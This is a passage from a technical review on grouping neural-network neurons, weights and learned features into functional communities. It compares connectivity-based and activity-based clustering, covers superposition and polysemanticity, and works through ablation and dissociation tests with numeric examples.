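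The random set was a demanding comparison, because its matrices were the same type as the community's and came from only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the two sets would perform about equally well even if the community had a real function. The result of fine-tuning all matrices is also hard to interpret, since more weights could be adjusted. Fine-tuning shows where a model can learn, which may differ from where it already performs a task. Removing a community's matrices and measuring the effect on different skills would have tested its function more directly.

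The poor match with human categories may also come from the way the graph was built. If pruning kept the same share of every matrix for every dataset, the link between two skills would depend only on how often questions required each of them, and there would be no real pattern for Louvain to detect. Differences between datasets have to be large enough to remain detectable after this averaging and despite any errors in ChatGPT's choice of skills.

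Han and colleagues found a much closer match using neurons instead of matrices. They clustered their 46 tasks by how many important neurons the tasks shared, then compared the clusters with four areas of human thought: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.78. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Their models were also larger, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. In GPT-2, an older and weaker model, language was separate from the other areas, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. The earlier study may therefore have found no human-like groups because its measurements were coarse, its models were less capable, or both.

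### Activity, influence and both together

Shilov and colleagues tried eight ways of scoring neurons in a separate run with one million prompts. For each score, they selected the top five neurons per layer, built a new graph, clustered it and applied the same ablation tests. The table shows the share of 852,263 prompts explained by the first 10,000 communities, chosen in the order that added the most new prompts:

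| How neurons were scored | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient for the model's top word | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient for the top word | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next word in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two words | 8.74% |
| Gradient for the top word alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
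| Activation × size of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The gradient is relevant to joint clustering because it depends on both the weights that carry a neuron's effect to the output and which downstream neurons are active on a given input. Suppose a neuron connects to a later ReLU neuron with a weight of 2, and that neuron connects to the output with a weight of 0.5. The gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1 when the later neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, even though the weights are the same.

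A neuron's activation depends on its inputs, and its gradient measures its influence on the output, so multiplying the two combines the upstream and downstream views described earlier. Activation was useful only when combined with the gradient. The product explained more than 3.5 times as many prompts as activation alone and more than 1.5 times as many as the gradient alone.

The arbitrary scale of neurons does not explain most of these differences. Rescaling a neuron changes its gradient but not its activation times gradient, so the gradient alone was at a disadvantage. Standardised activation times gradient has the same disadvantage but still explained 9.04% of prompts, so most of the gain must have come from the activations. Scale also cannot account for the poor results of activity without a gradient, because two of those three scores do not depend on it.

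One of the two is activation multiplied by the size of the output weights, suggested in the discussion of attributes above as a way to remove the arbitrary scale. It did hardly better than activation alone, perhaps because later layers cancel or don't use much of a neuron's output.

The shuffled communities are a stricter control than random neurons. Shilov and colleagues started with communities that had explained at least one prompt and exchanged neurons between them within each layer. Every shuffled community kept its size and layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. The neurons were therefore still influential, but they were separated from their original partners. The fall from 9.94% to 2.91% shows that the grouping itself matters, which a comparison with random groups of ordinary neurons could not have shown. Communities found using the three scores without a gradient explained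 slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled communities.

The tests somewhat favour scores that include the gradient, because activation times gradient estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is what the tests do. This is reasonable if the aim is to find groups whose removal changes the model's predictions, but groups based on activation might do better at another task, such as identifying the subject of a text. Units other than neurons can also be grouped by activation. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues grouped features that were active together and changed the model's answers in predictable ways by removing or amplifying the groups. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations with a small number of active units. Researchers still disagree about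 whether such features are better units than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

The comparison is only indirect evidence for an attributed SBM. The scores determined which neurons entered the graph and which of them shared edges, but the clustering algorithm then used only the edges. Neurons had no separate attributes, so no model had to balance attributes against edges. The graph also left out the weights between neurons, so two members of a community may influence the same predictions without being strongly connected to each other.

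A better attribute might still improve the communities, or it might just count the same activation data twice. An analyst could test this by clustering the same neurons and edges, taken from the best score, with and without the attribute. A third run with the attribute shuffled among neurons in the same layer would show whether any improvement came from the measurements themselves. All three runs should return communities of similar sizes to allow for redundancy.

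## Why connectivity and activity can disagree

A weight determines how strongly one neuron's activation directly affects another's. The correlation between their activations also depends on the inputs and on every other route between the neurons, so the weight and the correlation can disagree even when both are measured perfectly. In the brain scans described earlier, communities matched activation only weakly, and in Llama-3.1-8B, activation alone poorly predicted which neurons affected the output. In image classifiers, groups from weights and groups from activations scored about equally well, but nobody compared which neurons each method grouped together.

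### Correlation without a connection

Suppose neurons A and B are in the same layer, and each receives only the input x, with a weight of 1. Their activations are always equal, so their correlation is 1, although no weight connects them. Their effects can still be opposite. If A adds its activation to the output P and B subtracts the same amount, ablating A lowers P and ablating B raises it. Ablating both leaves P unchanged, so an experimenter who only ablated them together would conclude that they had no function.

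If the edges are absolute weights, A and B have the same edges and the same mean activation, so a joint model will give them the same probability of belonging to each community. Signed weights give a reason to separate them, but their shared input and equal activation still favour keeping them together, so the outcome depends on how much the attributes count.

*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* lists three explanations for a correlation between two neurons: a causal link, shared input, and a side effect of correcting for something else. Selecting inputs can have the same kind of side effect. Suppose two unrelated neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and the analyst keeps only the inputs on which at least one is active. The three remaining cases (only the first neuron is active, only the second is, or both are) are equally common, and the correlation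 across them is −0.5. If a joint model uses squared correlations as edges, the choice of inputs alone gives these two neurons an edge of 0.25.

### A connection with little correlation

Now suppose neuron B adds up the activations of 25 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. One of them is A, and the other 24 contribute a variance of 24. The variance of B's sum is therefore 25, and its covariance with A is 1:

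$$\text{corr}(A, B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{25}} = 0.2$$

Raising A by 1 always raises B's sum by 1, yet A explains only 4% of the sum's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2. All 25 inputs together explain all of it. The cutoff of 0.3 that Horta and colleagues used would remove every one of these edges, so a joint model based on correlations would have to place B in a module using its attribute and any remaining edges.

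With weights as edges, B keeps all 25 links, and an SBM will tend to group it with other neurons that receive the same inputs. If each input averages 1, B's sum averages 25. A neuron that adds 13 of the same inputs and subtracts the other 12 has an average sum of 1. The absolute weights are the same for both neurons, but the activity attribute can show that they compute different things.

Two neurons can be strongly connected and still have uncorrelated activations. In a transformer, a neuron can affect a later one both directly and through a neuron in between. If the indirect route subtracts exactly what the direct route adds, the later neuron doesn't respond to the earlier one, despite the weight between them.

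### Activity with no effect

A neuron can be very active even if nothing later uses its output. Suppose such a neuron's incoming edges favour community A over community B by 20 to 1, and its mean activation favours A by 4 to 1. Members of A link to each of four later neurons with probability 0.6, and members of B with probability 0.2. This neuron links to none of the four, which is (0.4/0.8)⁴ = 1/16 as likely for a member of A as for a member of B. The combined odds are 20 × 4/16, or 5 to 1 for A. The joint model therefore assigns the neuron to A with 83% probability, even though removing it would not change the network's output.

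Multiplying mean activation by the size of the outgoing weights, as suggested earlier, would avoid some of this error, because the product is zero for this neuron.

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared neurons' activity with their effect on the output in a network of 36 neurons trained to continue a chaotic time series. It was an echo state network, in which the connections between neurons are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. For each neuron, they removed many combinations of the others and averaged the difference the neuron made to the output. One neuron's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was large. The neuron with the smallest output weight fluctuated widely but contributed comparatively little. The same relation between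 contribution and output weight appeared in 50 repetitions with different random seeds.

The arbitrary scale discussed earlier explains only part of this contrast. A large output weight can make up for a small activation, but multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant changes only the size, and perhaps the sign, of its contribution. The activation and the contribution would still be perfectly correlated over time. In the experiment, the correlations ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, with some near zero, because removing a neuron also changed how the others interacted.

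Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found a similar gap in the image classifier ResNet-50. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the score of the class the network favoured. Some highly active neurons lowered that score, and at every depth they examined, fewer neurons had large contributions than large activations. They then used sparse autoencoders to find sets of neurons that contributed together. Removing 2% of the neurons in a layer, chosen from the two sets most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, disabling a class required removing fewer neurons when the sets were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

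An active neuron whose removal does no harm may also have backups, other neurons that do the same job. In the language model described in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single interpretable unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Removing a neuron together with its backups can show whether it is redundant or unread, because only a redundant neuron starts to matter once its backups are gone, as the members of the "an" community did.

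### Divided activity with weakly divided weights

Training can separate the activity of two groups much more than their weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, to remember two bits. Brief pulses switched each bit on or off, and the network had to hold both values until the next pulse. The researchers divided the 40 neurons into two halves before training, then penalised mutual information between the halves to make the activity of each as uninformative as possible about the other's.

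All 20 networks learned the task, as did 20 trained without the penalty. Tomoda and colleagues measured how well the preset halves divided each network, using modularity scores for the correlations between neurons and for the recurrent weights. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.5. They repeated the experiment with networks of 100 neurons that had to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals:

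| Task and training | Modularity of activity | Modularity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory, with the penalty | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Two-bit memory, without the penalty | −0.016 | – |
| Signal separation, with the penalty and L2 | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation, with the penalty but no L2 | 0.380 | 0.013 |

Without L2, the division in activity was just as clear, but the recurrent weights hardly showed it. An analyst who clustered only those weights would probably have missed the division.

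The penalty imposed the halves during training. Community detection on the correlations in the signal task then recovered them almost perfectly, with an NMI of 0.926. In networks trained without the penalty, the halves were arbitrary labels, so these networks' score of −0.016 doesn't rule out communities that cut across the halves.

Activity also became modular before the weights did. In the memory task, the modularity of activity rose quickly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while that of the weights rose more gradually. Tomoda and colleagues take this as a sign that functional specialisation probably drives structural change. A simpler explanation is that the penalty acts directly on activity and does not include the weights. The time course covers only the ten memory networks that developed a clear structure.

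In the other ten, the modularity of the weights stayed below 0.1. In the example the researchers examined, one half handled both bits, while the other had lost most of its connections and produced mainly noise. Noise shares little information with anything, so this kept the penalty low. Independent activity is therefore not enough to show that both groups have a function.

The choice of which weights to count as edges probably exaggerated the disagreement. In the memory task, each half's input and output weights favoured one of the two bits, with average separation scores of 0.623 and 0.526 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are not comparable with modularity, but they show that the division was clearer in the input and output weights. In the signal task, each neuron had three sets of recurrent weights, but the modularity score used only one.

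### Divided weights with shared functions

The opposite can also happen. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons and varied $p$, the share of possible links between the modules that were present. In the main experiment, each module saw a different handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the two, depending on whether their sum was odd or even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and receive only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

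For this design, modularity depends only on $p$:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They tested how well a new classifier could identify each digit from one module's activity, how much ablating a module reduced accuracy on each digit, and how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. By all three measures, the modules were only weakly specialised even when $Q$ was above 0.4.

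At $Q = 0.4$, about 11% of the possible links between the modules exist, or 69 in each direction. That is far more than it takes to send one bit, so each module can also receive a good deal of information about the other's digit. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where fewer than about 1% of the possible links remain.

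These modules were much more separate than the groups Filan and colleagues found in image classifiers. At $Q = 0.4$, only 10% of a module's links lead to the other module. In ResNet-50, 34.4% of a typical group's edge strength led out of the group. The comparison is rough, because ResNet-50 had more groups and its figure is based on edge strength instead of the number of links. Still, it suggests that statistically significant communities in the weights may be far from separate enough to guarantee separate functions.

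Specialisation also depended on the task and the inputs. It was weaker when the two digits were often the same, and stronger when the modules received letters from two different sets. It could also change while the network processed a single pair of digits. With many links between the modules, it fell as soon as they began to communicate. Activations averaged over a whole run would hide this, and a joint model would treat the module as having one role throughout.

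The measures could also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied information about its own digit. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a form of specialisation, but the deciding module scored as unspecialised because it had to recognise both digits.

### When activity must reveal the connections

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which activity alone contains enough information to recover groups in the connections. Coelho, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *First and second order firing statistics of large neuronal networks*, studied a simplified model of biological neurons, or cells, that either fire or stay silent at each step. An SBM generates the connections, and the chance that cell $i$ fires is

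$$\Pr(x_i = 1) = \lambda + \sum_j a_{ji}\, x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a spontaneous rate shared by all cells, $x_j$ is 1 if cell $j$ fired at the previous step, and $a_{ji}$ is the effect of $j$ on $i$. They proved that, in a large network, all cells in a community fire at nearly the same average rate. If the average total input to a cell is the same in every community, all the communities have the same rate. If not, at least two of them differ, although others may still share a rate.

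Suppose there are two equal communities, all effects are positive, and $\lambda = 0.35$. If every cell fired, a cell's own community would raise its chance of firing by 0.2 and the other would raise it by 0.1. The average rate $r$ then satisfies $r = 0.35 + 0.3r$, so it is 0.5 in both communities, and mean activity can't distinguish them. If the internal effect in the second community were 0.1, the rates would be 0.49 and 0.44, and mean activity would distinguish them.

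Even with equal rates, correlations still contain information about which cells share a community, because cells in the same community vary together slightly more, though the difference can be tiny. For 1,000 cells with the first set of numbers, the formulas of Coelho and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.00011 within a community and 0.00009 between communities. After a million recorded steps, the chance error in a single correlation would be about 0.001, or 50 times the difference, so an algorithm would have to combine evidence from very many pairs.

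*Community Detection for Binary Graphical Models in High Dimension* (Chevallier and Ost, 2024) describes a network with two groups of cells, one that excites the cells it connects to and one that inhibits them. Every possible connection has the same probability, so the absolute weights contain no communities. The groups also have nearly the same mean activity because they receive the same mix of inputs. Chevallier and Ost recovered the groups by adding up, for each cell, the covariances between its firing and that of every cell one step later. The share of misclassified cells approaches zero if the number of recorded steps grows faster than the number of cells, apart from logarithmic factors. Their guarantee of no errors requires the number of steps to grow faster than the square of the number of cells, which for 1,000 cells means well over a million steps.

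Both results assume many weak, random connections whose effects add up, and no outside signal that drives some cells together. Trained networks break these conditions because training sets their weights, their neurons are nonlinear, and shared inputs cause much of their activity. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that activity will reveal the groups in a trained network's weights.

How closely activity matches connectivity also depends on the network's state and its inputs. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulated biological networks and tried to infer their connections from activity. This generally worked best between two extremes, with all the neurons firing together at one end and noise dominating at the other, though the pattern was weaker in highly modular networks. Analysts of artificial networks can avoid similar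 extremes by choosing suitable inputs. For example, if the inputs are nearly identical, the activations hardly vary and correlations between them reveal little.

### How to read a disagreement

Noise alone can make communities found from weights differ from those found from activations, so it is the first thing to rule out. An analyst can cluster the activations separately for two halves of the inputs, and cluster the weights from several starting points, using the same number of communities each time. If the communities from the two halves agree at an NMI of 0.6, and those from weights and activations agree at 0.55, noise could explain most of the disagreement.

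A larger gap may come from the choice of edges or attributes. The analyst can restore the signs of the weights, normalise their scale, include input and output weights, and replace mean activation with an estimate of each neuron's effect on the output. It also helps to record activations on inputs where features that usually occur together vary independently.

If both sets of communities are stable and still differ after these changes, the network may have two real organisations. Ablation can test this using tasks suited to each set.

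An analyst can check a joint model for the same problem by testing its assumption that edges and attributes are independent within a community. *Exact Recovery in the Data Block Model* (2026) states this assumption formally. After fitting the model, the analyst can test whether neurons with similar attributes in each community have stronger edges between them than when the attributes are shuffled among neurons in the same layer. If they do, the communities have not captured everything that links activity to connectivity. Passing this check does not prove that there is a single organisation, because two unrelated groupings, one in the weights and one in the activity, would also pass.

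## Whether single neurons are the right units to group

All the methods described so far group whole neurons, which works badly if one neuron serves several computations. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous of these "polysemantic" neurons, one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem is harder if a computation depends on a combination of activations spread over many neurons, because there may then be no grouping of neurons that isolates it.

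### Two features on two neurons

A feature is a quantity that a network represents, such as how furry an object looks. Suppose a layer of two neurons with no nonlinear function has to pass on two features, $f$ and $g$. It could give each feature its own neuron, but it could also mix them:

$$h_1 = f - g, \qquad h_2 = f + g$$

The next layer can recover both features exactly:

$$f = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}, \qquad g = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{2}$$

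When $f = 4$ and $g = 2$, the activations are 2 and 6, and the next layer recovers 4 and 2. Apart from a constant factor, this mixing is a 45-degree rotation. If we plot one neuron's activation against the other's, $f$ runs along one diagonal and $g$ along the other.

Ablating neuron 1 makes the next layer compute 3 for both features, and ablating neuron 2 makes it compute $f = 1$ and $g = -1$. The only way to split two neurons into two groups is to put one in each, so grouping neurons can't separate the features, because each ablation damages both. Subtracting the average activation, 4, from both neurons removes a direction instead. The subtraction leaves activations of −2 and 2, from which the next layer computes $f = 0$ and $g = 2$, so $f$ is removed and $g$ is unchanged.

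A joint model would not detect this. If $f$ and $g$ are independent and have equal variance, the two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance too. Each neuron's absolute weights also connect it equally to both features.

Researchers often call this problem superposition, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* separates the two. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. When two features are active with that value, each reads as only 0.5, so the arrangement works best if features are rarely active together. An article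 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that superposition can arise in training when the useful features are rare in the data.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues tested how much the choice of units matters in recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For a pair of tasks, they multiplied the activations $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $Q$ and divided the result into three blocks:

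$$Q\mathbf{h} = [\mathbf{z}_A,\; \mathbf{z}_B,\; \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}]$$

The first two blocks are for tasks A and B, and the third holds everything else. At the neuron level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons. At the rotation level, $Q$ may mix neurons, as in the example above. At the linear level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others, so the directions for the two tasks need not be perpendicular.

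The researchers trained $Q$ so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own block. To ablate a block, they set it to zero at every time step and converted the result back into activations. Each ablation should lower accuracy on the block's own task and spare the other task. If $s$ is the smaller of the two drops on a block's own task, and $t$ is the larger of the two drops on the other task, the double-dissociation index (DDI) is

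$$\text{DDI} = \max(s - t,\; 0)$$

If the two ablations lower accuracy by 60 and 50 percentage points on their own tasks and by 10 and 5 on each other's tasks, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

To choose neurons for each task, Saha and colleagues ranked them by fractional task variance (FTV), which compares how much neuron $i$ varies across trials of each task:

$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i) - \text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i) + \text{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

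A neuron with a variance of 3 in task A and 1 in task B has an FTV of 0.5. FTV would be a convenient attribute for joint clustering because rescaling a neuron doesn't change it. But it fails in the two-neuron example when task A varies only $f$ and task B varies only $g$ by the same amount. Both neurons then have an FTV of 0, even though the tasks use separate directions.

The main comparison used one task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and another that requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1:

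| Network | Size of FTV | DDI, neurons | DDI, rotation | DDI, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The search was not exhaustive, but the result suggests that clustering these neurons would miss a real division of labour, whichever edges and attributes it used.

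Several controls suggest that even a flexible enough map cannot produce a dissociation in every network. The best linear map reached an index of only 0.052 for pairs of tasks that share a computation. In ten other tanh networks, which had to judge either motion or colour, linear maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Rotations also failed in these networks, so the directions for motion and colour were apparently not perpendicular.

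In the same networks, finding information along a direction did not mean that the network needed that direction. The single directions that best predicted motion and colour explained 77% and 76% of the variance, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The choice of unit matters for Saha and colleagues' results on pretrained models, which they tested with retrieval instead of ablation. In the image model Swin-Base, they separated content and style into two blocks, then looked up each image's nearest neighbours in each block. When they used a linear map to form the blocks, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. When they used groups of neurons, the ratio was only 1.1. They found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models. These tests show where the information is, but not whether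 the model depends on it.

They also used the output of the models' penultimate layer. In a transformer, this output normally comes from the residual stream, which doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. We therefore have less reason to expect features to line up with single units there than in the MLP neurons that the earlier language-model studies grouped.

### Evidence for neurons

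Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that preserves Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which are mixtures of those neurons. With an improved attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. Circuits made of learned features were no smaller than those made of neurons.

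A small set of neurons can still need many edges. Arora and colleagues scored each edge by how much of the target neuron's effect on the output came from the source neuron. Among the 1,000 most influential neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. It scores edges by combining weights with activation statistics, and replacing all but a small share of a neuron's inputs with averages largely preserved that neuron's activity. Either kind of score could define the edges in a joint model.

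Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. But the researchers chose these neurons by hand, and they list principled clustering as an open problem.

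Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a broader case using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's uses into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

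How far the sparsity extends is disputed. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original figure for Qwen also leaves out an expert that is always on. Counting that expert raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

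Sparsity also doesn't show that each neuron serves only one task, since the 200 neurons for agreement could serve many others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A partition requires more than this, because it keeps each neuron in the same group on every input. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote a Gospel. Grouping by effect could place this neuron with others that promote "John", but grouping by input would have to place it with either software neurons or religion neurons.

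Han and colleagues' ablations are better evidence for separate functions, since disrupting language neurons hardly affected other kinds of task. This is compatible with Saha and colleagues' findings in tanh networks, because the usual activation functions in language models are closer to softplus than to tanh, and in the softplus networks, groups of neurons did nearly as well as rotations.

### Splitting neurons into smaller nodes

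A neuron that does different jobs on different inputs can enter the graph as several nodes. The modes of Tigges and colleagues are one way to divide it. *DUNE* (2026) learns to split neurons into subunits. It split one neuron, which responds to chemical, biological and software-related text, into 19 subunits. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) divides a neuron's activations into ranges. Intervening on one range did much less damage to other concepts than silencing the whole neuron.

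Experimenters could then compute each node's edges and attributes using only the inputs on which that mode, subunit or range is active. They could ablate the node by silencing the neuron on those inputs alone. This would help with the "John" neuron, but not with the rotation, where both neurons carry both features at once.

Parameters can be nodes too, so in the two-neuron example we can group all the weights that connect the neurons to the input or output for $f$, and do the same for $g$. Setting the first group to zero removes $f$ and leaves $g$ intact, which no grouping of neurons could do. This works because the inputs and outputs are not mixed. In a deep network, the neighbouring layers may mix features as well, and then a single weight also contributes to several of them.

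*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) fits this expectation. In transformers trained to have few nonzero weights, a substantial share of those weights had interpretable explanations, while almost none did in dense models. One neuron that detects numbers had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own description, such as single-digit or three-digit numbers. An analyst could treat such weights as nodes, link those that matter on the same inputs, and use how often each one matters as its attribute. In dense models, the nodes would probably have to be combinations of weights.

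### Clustering learned features

Learned features address the rotation more directly. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes, a sparse autoencoder looks for directions in a layer's activations instead of relying on its neurons. It approximates the activations as

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k$$

where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $a_k$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any one input. A transcoder is similar, but uses a layer's input to predict its output. If features are the nodes, a community can represent a computation spread over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several communities.

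*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters such features by whether they fire on the same samples. The strength of an edge between features $g$ and $h$ is their normalised mutual information:

$$\widehat{MI}(g,h) = \frac{MI(g,h)}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

Here $H_g$ is the entropy of whether feature $g$ fires. Keeping the strongest 1% of pairs and running the Leiden algorithm gave 814 clusters with at least four features each.

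*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies Leiden clustering to a model of gene activity and finds 141 modules across 18 layers. Its edges use pointwise mutual information:

$$PMI(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}$$

Pointwise mutual information depends partly on how often features fire. Two features that always fire together score 6.6 if they fire on 1% of tokens but 3.3 if they fire on 10%, while the normalised score is 1 in both cases. A joint model that used the unnormalised score for edges and firing frequency as an attribute would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

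A feature's direction is a more informative attribute. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups features by co-firing into "lobes", one of which specialises in code and mathematics, and finds that features in the same lobe also tend to have similar directions. The paper compares co-firing with direction but doesn't fit a joint model to them. A Gaussian attribute term for directions with 4,096 coordinates would need a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million separate entries per community, so an analyst would first have to compress the directions.

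Co-firing and firing frequency both measure activity, so clustering on them leaves out the weights. For transcoders, the analyst could include the weights by multiplying one feature's output direction by a later feature's input direction, which gives an edge like the virtual weights between neurons. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead groups features by their role in circuits, combining those that repeatedly end up in the same part of simplified circuits. One of these groups helps the model recognise repeated text.

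Groups of features still need to be tested by ablation, as Deng and colleagues did with their groups of co-active features. Replacing neurons with features also adds a new source of error. Arora and colleagues note that autoencoders only approximate the original activations and may split one concept into several features. A community might then consist only of the pieces of a single concept. Repeating the analysis with autoencoders of different sizes would help to detect this. Autoencoders can also find features that look meaningful in networks with random weights, so such a network makes a useful control.

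### Letting communities overlap

Shilov and colleagues suggest overlapping communities as an extension of their method. In a mixed-membership block model, node $i$ has a share $\pi_{ic}$ in each community $c$, and its shares add up to 1. The chance of an edge averages over the shares of both nodes:

$$\Pr(A_{ij} = 1) = \sum_{c,d} \pi_{ic}\, \pi_{jd}\, \theta_{cd}$$

For example, two neurons might be linked with probability 0.6 if they are in the same community and 0.2 if they are in different ones. A neuron that belongs equally to communities A and B would then link to a full member of either with probability 0.4. A neuron's attributes could help predict its share in each community. A neuron with an FTV near 0, for instance, would be more likely to belong to the communities for both tasks.

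This answers the part of the objection about neurons with several functions, but it makes testing harder. Ablating all of A's neurons also removes those it shares with B, so an experimenter should ablate the shared and unshared neurons separately.

Letting communities overlap does not solve the problem of features that are rotated relative to the neurons. Both neurons in the example would belong half to $f$ and half to $g$, so the two communities would be identical, and halving both activations would halve both features. The features differ in a sign, because $f$ adds the two activations and $g$ subtracts one from the other. Membership shares cannot be negative, so they cannot represent this difference. They also lose a sign for any two perpendicular directions that share neurons, because the dot product of those directions can be zero only if at least one coefficient is negative.

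Methods that allow signed coefficients can represent such directions. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva decompose MLP activations with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. Each feature is a weighted combination of neurons, and a neuron can have a positive weight in one feature and a negative weight in another.

An analyst can test whether a layer needs this extra freedom by computing the double-dissociation index for groups of neurons and for rotations, using the same tasks and block size. If the two scores are close, as in the softplus networks, grouping neurons loses little. A gap like the one in the tanh networks means the nodes should be directions rather than single neurons.
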